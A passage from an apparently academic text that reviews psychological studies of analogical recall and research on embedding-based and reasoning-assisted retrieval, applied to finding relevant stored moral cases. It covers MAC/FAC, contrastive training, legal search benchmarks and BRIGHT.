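Puzzle experiments mix several abilities together, because solving the tumour problem takes recall, mapping and some adaptation. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, separated recall from the judgement of how good a match is. They wrote sets of stories in which each original had several variants. In one original, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. She realises that he wants her feathers and offers him some, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. The variants keep roughly the same events but differ in what else they share with the original:

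- An overall match keeps the characters and the plot. A sportsman shoots at an eagle and misses, she gives him tail feathers, and he promises to leave eagles alone.
- A surface match keeps the characters but changes the causal order. The eagle gives the sportsman feathers in return for his promise, and he later kills her with a bolt that carries them.
- An analogy keeps the plot but changes the characters. A country's missiles miss its neighbour, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace.
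- An events-only match changes both. A country sells its neighbour a supercomputer in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway, with missiles guided by supercomputers.

The surface match is close to what this subject calls a near disanalogy, and the analogy is a far one.

In the first experiment, 30 students read 32 stories, 18 of them originals and the rest filler. About a week later they read 18 new stories, split equally among surface matches, analogies and events-only matches, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They then rated each pair for soundness, meaning how well one could infer the second story from the first. The students recalled the original for 78% of the surface matches, 44% of the analogies and 25% of the events-only matches. But they rated the analogies sounder than the surface matches, at 4.40 against 2.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. They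 mostly failed to recall the stories they considered the best matches.

One objection was that the rating instructions had warned people against superficial resemblance. In the second experiment, Gentner and colleagues therefore had separate groups rate the pairs without that warning. They also added the overall matches and asked another group how similar each pair was.

| New story | Original recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
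|---|---|---|---|
| Overall match | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Surface match | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Analogy | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Sharing characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, while sharing the plot raised it by about three, which was not statistically significant. Soundness ratings showed the reverse pattern, rising far more with a shared plot than with shared characters. People rated analogies as more similar to the originals than surface matches were, but recalled the originals far less often when given analogies, so they were not simply recalling whatever seemed most similar. Across the 80 pairs, recall had almost no correlation with soundness (0.008) and only a weak, non-significant one with similarity (0.17).

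Shared characters might help only because they bring typical plots to mind, as warring countries suggest invasions and treaties. The third experiment tested this with stories that had the same kinds of characters and almost nothing else in common. In one original, a small country conquers another and loses both to a powerful neighbour. In its counterpart, three countries compete for tourists until a hurricane ruins them all. People recalled the original only 17% of the time when given such a story, and 7% of the time when given an analogy, which shared the original's plot but not its characters.

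The last experiment checked whether people had remembered the plots. A week after reading the originals, 14 students saw the overall match and the surface match together and chose which one fitted the story they had read. They picked the overall match 82% of the time, which they could do only if they remembered the plot. Another 13 students chose between the analogy and the events-only match, and were right 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. So people who remembered the plot could not retrieve it when they read a story with different characters, even when the right answer was one of the two options. Recognising a far analogy seems to be easy only when people can see both situations at once.

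#### Lasers, ultrasound and a broken light bulb

Holyoak and Koh had found a larger role for structure in recall six years earlier. They gave 63 students one of four stories about repairing the filament of an expensive light bulb, and then the tumour problem. In every version the repairers aim several weak beams at the filament from different directions. Depending on the version, they use either a laser, which resembles the doctor's X-rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. A single strong beam won't work, either because it would shatter the glass, just as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue, or because no machine is powerful enough to make one.

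| Story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, the instrument and the obstacle mattered about equally. Once people knew the story was relevant, the instrument made little difference (68% for lasers and 64% for ultrasound), but the obstacle still mattered (78% for fragile glass and 54% for weak machines).

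In both studies, surface likeness affected whether people thought of a case much more than whether they could use it. The results differ on how much structure contributes to recall, probably mostly because of the studies' designs. Holyoak and Koh's students had to remember one story, which they had read and summarised earlier in the same 40-minute session, while students in the 1993 study had to remember 32 stories after a week. Gentner and colleagues also point out that people solving a problem may discard remindings that look useless, so the remindings recorded already reflect some judgement about structure. A large collection of stored cases is more like the 1993 set-up.

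Holyoak and Koh also define surface features differently from Gentner. They call a feature structural if changing it would change what achieves the goal, and superficial otherwise. Gentner goes by the form of a statement, that is, whether it describes one thing or relates several. Holyoak and Koh's definition is closer to what a relevance judge needs, since the mother's dementia is only an attribute in Gentner's sense but a great deal depends on it.

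### Many are called but few are chosen

Forbus and colleagues built a computer model of this pattern and named it MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". They started from the structure-mapping engine, a program that carries out the full comparison Gentner's theory describes. They argue that this comparison is too slow for a mind to run between a new situation and everything in memory, so the model works in two stages.

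1. For every story in memory, the model keeps a content vector, a list of how many times each predicate occurs. Predicates include attributes such as "hawk", relations such as "attack" and connectives such as "cause". The list omits who did what to whom, so "the hunter attacked the hawk" and "the hawk attacked the hunter" have identical vectors.
2. When a new story comes in, the model scales all vectors to length 1 and takes the dot product of the new vector with each stored one, which amounts to cosine similarity.
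3. It keeps the story with the highest score and any others within 10% of that score.
4. The structure-mapping engine then compares the new story with each survivor. It first pairs up statements that use the same predicate, then combines those pairs into mappings in which every part has one partner and one role. A match between two relations passes some of its score down to the things they connect, so a deep, connected system beats the same number of scattered matches.
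5. The model outputs the best mapping and any others within 10% of it.

Suppose the collection holds S and one other case, D: "My neighbour is in hospital. May I look through the papers in his flat to find out what he earns?" The verdict on D is "refuse". The new case is F, in which the neighbour is in a coma and his rent is unpaid. If each case is encoded as ten predicates, used once each, and F shares seven with D and five with S, then D scores 0.7 and S scores 0.5. Cases scoring below 0.63 are dropped, so only D reaches the second stage.

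The structure-mapping engine would have ranked S higher, because in S an owner's incapacity leads someone to pay a bill for her. But it never compares S with F, because it receives only the list from the first stage and S isn't on it, so improving the second stage wouldn't help. The remedies are to keep a longer list, to change what the first stage counts, or, in a collection of a few hundred cases, to skip the first stage and run the careful comparison on every case. Case law grounding has the same weakness, since its embedding search comes before any judgement of relevance.

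For their simulations, Forbus and colleagues encoded nine of the 1993 story sets by hand. In one test, the memory held the nine originals and their nine events-only variants, and the model had to find each original from another variant. It found all nine from the overall matches, eight from the surface matches and six from the analogies. Every original that passed the first stage also passed the second, so the three missing analogies were all lost, as one would expect, in the first stage, which uses little computation.

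In a harder test, memory held all four variants of each story, 36 in total, and the originals served as cues. The first stage let through the surface match for seven of the nine originals but the analogy for only three. The second stage then kept four of the seven surface matches and two of the three analogies. In both tests, the program retrieved overall matches most often, then surface matches, then analogies, as people do. Its retrieval rates in the easier test were much higher than people's, which is unsurprising because it had only 18 stories to search and, unlike people, no week-long delay before retrieval.

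Far analogies sometimes pass the first stage because the content vector counts relations as well as attributes, but attributes are so numerous that this is rare. The encoded hawk story has more than twenty statements such as "the feathers are soft" and "the deer has hooves", which all count in the dot product although they don't matter to the plot. Someone chose those statements, and a leaner encoding would produce different scores. The model is good evidence that a two-stage process can produce the human pattern, but weaker evidence about how retrieval would work in any particular collection of texts.

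It also offers an explanation of why experts do better. The psychologist Laura Novick found that expert mathematicians were more likely than novices to recall an earlier problem with the same structure, and quicker to reject one that only looked similar. Gentner and colleagues suggest that experts describe all the situations in their field with the same relational terms. Those terms then appear in the vectors of both the old and new cases, so even a crude count of terms will match them.

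Like the fallback rule in case law grounding, the basic version of MAC/FAC always returns something, even when the best match is poor. Its designers considered adding a minimum score.

### Does structure ever lead the way?

Other psychologists objected that people's memory for strange stories about hawks and supercomputers is a poor guide to everyday remembering. In experiments by Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar in 2000, people asked to come up with analogies for a persuasive argument mostly produced ones with little surface resemblance to the topic. However, they might have been inventing these analogies on the spot rather than recalling them.

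Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino addressed that doubt in 2015 with popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that their participants had already seen. Each participant had to argue about a new scenario that paralleled one in a film. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that 70% recalled and used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. She takes this to support the view that people rarely make far analogies unprompted, though 30% is well above the 7 to 12% in the later hawk experiments.

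*Challenging the superficial similarities superiority account for analogical retrieval* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2017) presents the most direct challenge. The study used stories about ordinary social life. In one, Luigi sells pizza from a truck, and a rival, Lorenzo, parks beside him and takes his customers. Luigi gives Lorenzo his dough recipe, and Lorenzo gratefully moves elsewhere. Participants had earlier read about Julie, who helps a classmate dress better although they both like the same boy. The classmate then stops pursuing him. Participants had also read about two men who sell pizza in Italian suits in one market and sausages in German costume in another.

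Among participants who recalled either kind of story, about 85% recalled the one with the same structure, even though the booklet contained three stories that resembled the new one on the surface. When it contained only one such story, about 81% did. Raynal and colleagues argue that everyone is an expert in social life, so people understand the pizza story through a familiar idea, such as winning over a rival with kindness, which reminds them of Julie's story.

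This result is encouraging for moral cases, which are also mostly about social life. But the test was much easier than the 1993 one. Participants read six stories and a single new one in the same sitting, so they had few stories to search and little time to forget them. Someone with six stories in mind can almost compare the new one with each of them, which is closer to recognition than to searching a large memory.

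Raynal and colleagues also criticise the 1993 materials. The story of the eagle who trades feathers for a promise has much the same plot as Karla until the ending, so this "surface" match also shared much of the original's structure. The criticism is fair for the 53% recall rate for surface matches, but it applies much less to the story of the tourists and the hurricane. That story shared few relations with its original and was still recalled more often than the analogies, though the advantage was small (17% against 7%).

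#### The kind world

If memory does favour surface likeness, that may rarely cause problems. Under what Gentner and colleagues call the kind world hypothesis, things that look alike in ordinary experience usually work alike. Something that looks like a tiger probably is one. A search by appearance is fast and will mostly return cases that are also structurally similar. They add that a large memory indexed by structure might bring too many cases to mind, and that beginners who don't yet know which relations matter in a field are safer keeping the concrete details.

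Raynal and colleagues accept that objects tend to come with typical relations, since two pizza sellers in one square are likely to be competitors. But they point out that when people recall a case that is similar in both surface and structure, we therefore can't attribute the recall to surface similarity, because two stories about pizza sellers are usually closer in structure as well. The film study is open to the same objection.

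In a collection of moral cases, how reliably surface similarity predicts the right verdict depends on which prompts arrive. Most requests about a parent's email and unpaid bills probably deserve the same answer as S. But people would want precedents for the prompts that simple rules and obvious comparisons don't settle, and copying the nearest verdicts did poorly on the hard cases that Chen and Zhang chose. People who want help that a system would refuse also have a reason to make their request look like an acceptable one. Surface search should therefore work better on a random sample of prompts than on the prompts that matter most.

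### Comparing two examples helps people find a third

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, found a way to improve recall of far analogies without training beforehand. Their participants learned about contingent contracts, which are agreements whose terms depend on the outcome of a future event. In the first experiment, 124 management consultants read two examples and then tried to recall a case from their own experience that used the same principle. Half described what the two examples had in common, while the others described each example separately.

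Of the consultants who compared the two examples, 63% recalled a true analogy, against 42% of the others. Comparing also helped in a later negotiation, where 59% of the pairs who had compared the examples agreed on a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs. The two examples were on consecutive pages, yet only 17% of the consultants who didn't have to compare them made any link between them.

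A second experiment found the same benefit for accounting students with little work experience. A third, with 50 business students and a second negotiation principle, added a group who read only one example. The examples this group recalled scored 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Students who read two examples separately did no better, also averaging 0.50, while students who compared the two averaged 1.08.

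People might again have made up memories to fit the principle, but the gap was about as large (80% against 56%) among consultants' examples whose source the researchers could verify. Gentner and colleagues also report similar effects in two further experiments in which they controlled what people had to remember.

They attribute the benefit to the abstract description, or schema, that people form when they compare examples. The schema keeps the relations the examples share and drops the details that differ, which would have lowered the match with any third case. In the earlier example, F shares five predicates with S, but the other five in each lower the score to 0.5. If somebody had compared S with another case of the same kind and stored a schema of just the five shared predicates, its score with F would be 5 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.71. This is slightly above D's 0.7, so the schema would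 reach the second stage, where structure determines the result.

The results concern business negotiations, not moral verdicts, but the explanation doesn't depend on the subject. A schema of this kind needs pairs like S and F, which differ on the surface but agree in what decides them. The variants in Feng and colleagues' case repositories wouldn't work, because they keep the surface and change the deciding fact. The practical difficulty is that people or models must first notice suitable pairs. They would do this while building the collection, when there is time to do it carefully, rather than during a search.

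### Language models with both stories in front of them

In 2023, Taylor Webb and co-authors compared the language model GPT-3 with people on a range of analogy problems. Gentner describes the model's overall performance as quite good, but it did not do well on story analogies. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on similar problems that were not in the models' training data, and both did substantially worse than people. This suggests that some of GPT-3's earlier success came from familiarity with the problems.

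*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test that separates the kinds of similarity more carefully. It starts from 2,500 short stories, each of which other researchers had matched with one of 250 proverbs, such as "no pain, no gain". Two stories count as analogous if they share a proverb. For each item, the model reads one story and chooses which of two others is analogous to it. The wrong answer, or distractor, has a different proverb.

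Either candidate can be near or far in surface likeness to the first story. To measure this, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations, and compared the lists using embeddings. A near distractor resembles the first story in at least three of these five respects, and a far one in fewer. For the near analogies, GPT-3.5 drafted new stories and the researchers edited them by hand. Combining near and far analogies with near and far distractors gives four partitions, which contain 1,096 items in all, and guessing scores 50%.

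| Analogous story | Distractor | Sentence embeddings | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 84.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Near | Near | 71.5% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Far | Far | 12.6% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| Far | Near | 1.0% | 29.1% | 91.4% |

The bottom row matches the situation in which F arrives and the candidates are S and D. GPT-4 did worse than chance there, so it consistently favoured the story that looked similar. The human figures come from only two research assistants, who judged 120 items, but they agreed closely with each other and the gap between their results and GPT-4's is very large.

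The 1.0% for sentence embeddings mostly confirms that Sourati and colleagues built the partition as intended. For each story, they chose as the far analogy the story with the same proverb that was farthest from it according to the embedding model they later tested. This selection did not directly handicap the language models.

An older model, UnifiedQA-11B, scored 74.6% in the bottom row, far ahead of GPT-4, but only about 61% in each of the top two rows, so it may partly have favoured whichever story looked less similar. Showing GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 a few solved examples raised their scores on far analogies by nearly ten points but lowered them on near ones. GPT-4's scores changed little on either. Its written explanations referred to the stories' messages, but some relied on shared keywords, and in at least one case it described the right answer correctly and then picked the other story.

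These models are now several generations old, so their scores reflect the language models of 2023 and 2024 and are not a guide to current ones. Stories that share a proverb are also less closely related than cases that share a reason for a verdict. For example, two stories can both illustrate "no pain, no gain" when one describes admirable training and the other a coach's cruelty.

Even if newer models closed the whole gap on ARN, that wouldn't show whether a system can find far analogies. The test gives the model both candidates, one of which is always right, so it measures recognition. The model doesn't have to search the 2,500 stories for a match or say that there isn't one. A model with a perfect score could still give the wrong answer to F if the search that produced its list returned D but not S.

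## Matching by text embeddings

When F arrives, the search that should find S usually compares embeddings, as in case law grounding. An embedding model turns each text into a vector separately, before any comparison with other texts. Whether S is nearer to F or to N therefore depends on what the model learned to treat as similar.

### How training decides what is close

Developers train most embedding models on pairs of texts that should lie close together. The other texts in the same training batch serve as examples that should lie further away. The measure of closeness is again cosine similarity.

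Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, give a standard form of the training objective, called a contrastive loss. Take one text from a batch of *n* pairs. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be its cosine similarities with the second text of every pair, and let *s*₊ be the one for its own partner. The loss is

−log [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / (exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a small positive number that controls how heavily close rivals count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch has three pairs. If the text scores 0.8 with its partner and 0.6 and 0.1 with the other two, the loss is about 0.13. If the 0.8 and the 0.6 change places, so that a stranger is closer than the partner, the loss rises to about 2.13. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which pulls partners together and pushes everything else away.

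The choice of training pairs, not this formula, defines which texts count as alike. The unsupervised version of SimCSE, the method Park and colleagues used, pairs each sentence with itself. The model reads the sentence twice, with different random parts of its network switched off each time. Models built for search often learn from questions paired with passages that answer them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training examples built around sentences such as "I will go to school". That sentence is paired with "I will probably go to school", and the model is trained to place "I will not go to school" further away. A developer who wanted to sort texts by topic could instead pair "I will go to school" with "I will not go to school".

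Putta, Devasier and Li (2026), in *CaseFacts*, measured how much training on matched pairs improves retrieval. They had a language model use summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases to write claims about the law that a member of the public might make. A small general-purpose embedding model ranked the case behind a claim first about 30% of the time. Training on several thousand pairs of claims and cases changed which texts the model placed close together, without changing its size or design, and raised that figure to about 54%. The training and test claims come from the same pool of cases, so part of the gain may be familiarity with those cases.

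Tests of embeddings also depend on how similarity is defined. In *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, Novotna and Harasta (2025) measured the similarity of Czech Constitutional Court decisions by the overlap in their keywords, which court staff had assigned inconsistently over the years. They roughly estimate that two decisions with three keywords each would share none about 93% of the time. A low score may therefore be due to the keywords as much as the embeddings.

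### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented, and no real model has axes like these. Each text gets four numbers. The first is how much it concerns a mother and her email, and the second is how much it concerns a neighbour and his flat. The third is 1 if the owner cannot act and −1 if the owner can. The fourth is 1 if the purpose is to pay the owner's bill and −1 if it is to pry. With *t* as the weight of the topic, the three cases are:

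- S = (*t*, 0, 1, 1)
- N = (*t*, 0, −1, −1)
- F = (0, *t*, 1, 1)

Each vector has length √(*t*² + 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives *t*² − 2 for S and N, and 2 for S and F. The cosine of S with N is therefore (*t*² − 2)/(*t*² + 2), and the cosine of S with F is 2/(*t*² + 2).

| Topic weight *t* | S with N | S with F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
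| 3 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Once *t* exceeds 2, the near disanalogy is closer to S than the far analogy is. The vectors still contain the deciding features, but other features outweigh them.

The topic weight can also represent several separate details. If a text has *k* surface details and *m* deciding features, all with weight 1, the two cosines become (*k* − *m*)/(*k* + *m*) and *m*/(*k* + *m*), and N has the higher cosine whenever *k* is more than twice *m*. With two deciding features, five surface details are enough, and most descriptions of a real situation contain more than that.

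A near disanalogy that differs in only one feature is even harder. Suppose the mother has a broken leg but her child does want to pay the electricity bill. That case is (*t*, 0, −1, 1), and its cosine with S is *t*²/(*t*² + 2), which exceeds F's when *t* is greater than √2 (about 1.41). The case repositories described earlier contain many variants of this kind.

In the toy example, one could reduce the influence of topic by lowering *t*. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of them labelled as controlling topic, so anyone who wants topic to matter less has to retrain the model or change its input text.

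### The right topic and the wrong case

Legal search is useful evidence because lawyers and judges leave a record of the past cases they relied on. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) took passages from briefs to the US Supreme Court, hid a citation in each, and tested how well search methods could find the missing case among 24,525 candidates. The best method placed it in the top five results only 31.5% of the time. That method, ColBERT, keeps a separate embedding for each word, and Woo and colleagues had trained it on other briefs and added a second model to re-sort its results. Without extra training, three methods that represent a passage as a single vector placed the case in the top five between 4.2% and 7.3% of the time. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did so 19.6% of the time.

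A researcher on the team with legal expertise then reviewed 80 results in which both BM25 and ColBERT had missed the cited case. In more than three quarters of them, both methods had still found at least one case on the right topic. Some of these cases might have supported the argument nearly as well as the one the lawyers cited. But finding the right topic doesn't help with N, because N is on the right topic too.

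In *LegalPincite*, Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026) studied judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which often cite a particular paragraph of an earlier judgment. They compared each of 69 citing paragraphs with about 471,000 candidates, measuring how much of the citing paragraph's text reappeared in the same order in each candidate. For about 67% of the citing paragraphs, a candidate not marked as relevant matched better than any relevant one. The measure compares words, not embeddings, but the result shows how many strong distractors a large collection contains.

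Embeddings didn't solve the problem of distractors either. Rampisela and colleagues used other models to re-sort the top 50 paragraphs found by word matching. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant texts are nearer the top of the first ten. A relevant text at rank *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If only one text is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is missing from the first ten. Word matching scored 0.625. Re-sorting by the cosine similarity of embeddings from two models specialised in law lowered this to 0.456 and 0.430. A general model that processes both paragraphs together, instead of comparing separate embeddings, scored 0.583.

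The comparison somewhat favours word matching. The researchers had tuned the word-matching method, but not the other models, on these judgments. Courts also tend to repeat legal rules in set phrases, and the experts who checked some of the citations looked for another version of the same rule and did not count passages about the facts. Word matching should do well under those conditions. The result still gives reason to doubt that embeddings from a specialised model will automatically capture the similarities that specialists care about. It does not justify preferring word matching for moral cases, because a far analogy such as F shares few words with its precedent.

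#### Contradictions at high similarity

In *CaseFacts*, Putta and colleagues also measured how similar contradictory claims are. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of claims from different cases, drew 1,000 pairs from each band of width 0.1, and used a language model to label which pairs contradicted each other and which made the same point. About 95% of the pairs labeled as contradictions had a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95, and about 95% of those labeled as making the same point had one between 0.80 and 0.97. The two ranges mostly overlap, which makes sense because two claims must be about the same thing to contradict each other.

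The researchers then ran the language model on every pair in each range. It reported 1,946 contradictions among 199,203 pairs, or 0.98%, and 1,955 repetitions among 15,874 pairs. Most close pairs made different points about the same area of law, without contradicting or repeating each other. The model found about as many contradictions as repetitions.

These counts are rough. When Putta and colleagues ran the same language model on human-checked claims that should have contained no contradictions, it still flagged 4.5% of pairs as contradictory, so many of the 1,946 could be false alarms. A sample of 1,000 per band could also easily miss rare contradictions among low-similarity pairs, which make up most of the more than 25 million possible pairs.

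S is worth reading when its similarity score is high, but the score is weak evidence that its verdict applies. Copying the nearest case's verdict assumes that cases with similar texts usually have the same verdict. That assumption fails for the Supreme Court claims, where a close neighbour can state the opposite rule or, more often, give a sound verdict on a different question. Raising the similarity threshold doesn't help much, because a threshold of 0.95 would exclude nearly all the contradictions in the sample but also roughly nine in ten of the pairs that made the same point.

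Claims of this kind are short general statements of law, while stored moral cases describe situations, so the exact ranges won't apply to them. The same cause probably will, because changing a single fact in a case can reverse the verdict while leaving most of the text unchanged.

#### Are embeddings blind to "not"?

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example. Two long sentences about grants for former Fulbright scholars are identical except that one adds the words "very well". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

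Examples like this have given embeddings a reputation for being unable to represent negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that the usual tests exaggerate the problem. People reverse a statement by inserting or swapping a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. In the paper's texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful restatements shared only about 6%. A test that compares the two therefore mostly measures shared wording. On one small set, reversals had a higher cosine similarity to the original than restatements did every time. A fair test would also include reversals in new words and restatements that keep the original ones.

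That is a good argument about what embeddings contain, but it is less reassuring for anyone searching a collection of cases, because the unfair combination is the one that occurs there. N has most of S's wording but different reasons, while F has the same reasons as S in different wording.

Search methods also struggle with the second half of that combination. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) includes queries that share an abstract structure with their correct match but not a topic, such as two mathematical problems that yield to the same proof strategy. The difficulty arises very early, in retrieving the right text at all. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports an embedding model trained for such queries. Training raised its nDCG@10 from 0.096 to 0.211 on the task of finding passages in the same writing style, but more of the same training worsened its results on the other tasks. Embedding models can therefore learn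 to match texts by features other than topic, though the gain was modest and training for one hidden similarity can make a model worse at finding others.

### Training the space on moral labels

If closeness depends on the training pairs, one remedy is to train on pairs that people consider morally alike. Park and colleagues did this with 35,108 tweets about divisive subjects such as the Black Lives Matter protests, the MeToo movement and a US presidential election. Other researchers had already collected human labels for the tweets based on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into five concerns, each with a virtue and a vice. The ten resulting labels are care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A tweet could have several labels or be marked non-moral.

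Park and colleagues trained the model on triples of tweets. If the first tweet was labeled harm and betrayal, the second had the same two labels. The third had either the opposite labels (care and loyalty) or labels from other foundations (such as cheating and purity). Training moved the embeddings of the first two tweets closer together and pushed the third away. They compared the resulting embedding space with two that had not used the moral labels, one from SimCSE without further training and one from SimCSE after unsupervised training on the same tweets.

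Plots of the tweets showed no distinct moral groups after unsupervised training. After training with labels, the groups separated, with virtues on one side and vices on the other, even for tweets the model had not seen. A second test used a dictionary of words that psychologists associate with each of the ten labels. A program sorted the words into ten clusters by their embeddings, and the researchers calculated purity, the share of words that belong to the most common label in their cluster. Purity was 0.71 after training with labels, 0.56 for the original model and 0.45 after unsupervised training, so training on more text about moral subjects without labels made the clusters worse. The original model's embeddings divided most clearly into two groups, which fits earlier findings that embeddings contain a rough direction from "do" to "don't".

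Topic still affected the trained space. Care and purity were fairly close together, and Park and colleagues found that tweets with either label often contained the word "god", particularly tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion were also close, and tweets with those labels shared the words "Obama" and "protest".

The larger problem for stored cases is that moral foundations are much coarser than deciding facts. S and a copy of S in which the mother is well are both about looking after a parent, and an annotator would plausibly label both "care". The verdict depends on whether the mother can manage her own affairs, and no foundation corresponds to that. A space built on the ten labels might bring S and F together, since both involve care, but it would also bring in hundreds of other cases, including many near disanalogies. Tweets also tend to express approval or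 condemnation openly, while a person asking for help often expresses neither.

Finer training pairs would suit the task better. People could mark S and F as partners and N as a text to push away, and the variants in a case repository would supply many more texts like N, which search researchers call hard negatives. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hard negatives in bulk. The model was given a question and summaries of passages that help to answer it, and wrote passages on the same topic that leave out the evidence needed. An embedding model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 140,000 sets of questions, helpful passages and hard negatives, beat a general model twice its size on two difficult search tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives, because the helpful passages were specially written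 too. All the questions were factual or analytical, not moral.

Even a well-chosen set of pairs has a limit. Wang, Jiao and Liu (2026), in *CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report*, argue that contrastive training fixes one notion of relevance in the model's parameters, and the model then applies that notion to every query. But moral relevance depends on the question. If each stored case has a single fixed vector, S can't be close to F for one question and far from it for another.

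### Reasoning before the search

The other remedy changes the query instead of the stored cases. A language model reads the prompt, identifies its morally relevant features, and writes a new search query based on them. In the toy example, this removes the topic before the comparison.

Suppose F arrives, *t* is 3, and the collection holds S and D, the case of the neighbour in hospital whose papers someone wants to read out of curiosity about his income. If the man in D can speak for himself, D is (0, 3, −1, −1). The original F has a cosine of 0.64 with D and 0.18 with S, so the search ranks D above S. If the model rewrites F as "May I handle a payment for someone who cannot act?", the query becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), whose cosine is 0.43 with S and −0.43 with D. But if the model writes "May I look through my neighbour's papers?", the query becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), whose cosine is 0.90 with D and 0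 with S. The result depends on which description the model picks, as it does with the context strings in the moral graph.

#### Results on BRIGHT

BRIGHT, introduced in 2025, is the usual test of such methods. Its 1,384 queries are divided into twelve parts. In seven, the queries are questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the correct passages come from web pages linked in good answers. The wrong passages include pages that BRIGHT's makers found by searching for the same topic, so matching by topic does poorly.

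Wang and colleagues compared several methods on BRIGHT, including ReasonIR, an embedding model trained for difficult queries, and their own model, T1. ReasonIR embeds either the original query or a version rewritten by GPT-4. T1 generates a short chain of reasoning about the query, then embeds the query and reasoning together. Each stored text gets an ordinary embedding in advance. Scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

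| Part of BRIGHT | ReasonIR | ReasonIR, rewritten query | T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 24.4 | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| Biology questions | 26.2 | 43.6 | 57.4 |
| Programming problems (LeetCode) | 35.0 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AoPS) | 14.7 | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| Problems that use the same theorem | 31.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 |

Reasoning first clearly helps on average. *Learning When to Think* (October 2026) reports the same order for other models. The best model without reasoning scores 28.9, the best with queries rewritten by GPT-4 scores 32.1, and one that does its own reasoning scores 34.7.

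The last three rows matter more for stored cases because the right match is another problem with the same kind of solution, which is much more like a precedent. A biology question instead needs a passage that explains the answer, and a model that reasons towards the answer will produce many of the words in that passage. In the last three rows, reasoning helped when the link was a shared theorem but made the results worse for competition mathematics and programming, where T1 scored less than half as much as ReasonIR did on the original query. A likely explanation is that writing out a solution makes the query more similar to explanations and less similar to other problems. If so, a model that answered F at length before searching might find essays on the duties of neighbours and still miss S.

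In *Your Dense Retriever Is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner*, which aimed to reduce the computation needed for rewriting, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) similarly found that rewriting tends to shift the embeddings of different queries in related directions. On a scale where 0 means the directions cancel out and 1 means they are identical, the average agreement was 0.45. A small network can therefore learn to imitate the shift without generating any text. Sending suitable queries to this network and the rest to a language model reduced the computation for rewriting by 28% on average and improved the results by about 7%. On the programming problems, the small network scored 37.5 on average over three set-ups, compared with 23.1 for full rewriting. However, they had fine-tuned the network on 70% of BRIGHT and tested it on the rest, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have on a new collection.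 The network also works from the original embedding alone, so it can't restore a deciding fact that is missing from that embedding.

#### Searching more than once

An agent, meaning a language model that can run searches and read the results, can try again if its first rewrite doesn't work. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports an average of 53.4 for such an agent on four of BRIGHT's twelve parts. That is well above the averages for single searches, but those cover all twelve parts, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

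Zhao and colleagues examined repeated search more closely with BRIGHT-PRO, an expanded version of the StackExchange parts with 739 queries. Experts broke each query down into the points that a good answer must cover, almost four on average, and collected passages for each point. A method loses credit if it keeps returning passages on the same point. In a single search, the best embedding model scored 68.0 out of 100 and BM25 scored 40.3. But when an agent ran three rounds of searches with each, the answers based on BM25 were nearly as good, scoring 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.31 for the embedding model. The agent could try new words after each round, which made up for much of BM25's weakness.

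Rewording a search doesn't always get an agent past its first topic. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent searched twelve times in different words, but its 60 results contained only 28 different documents, all similar to one another. It never reached the two most important points. An agent that began with D could get stuck in the same way among cases about neighbours' papers.

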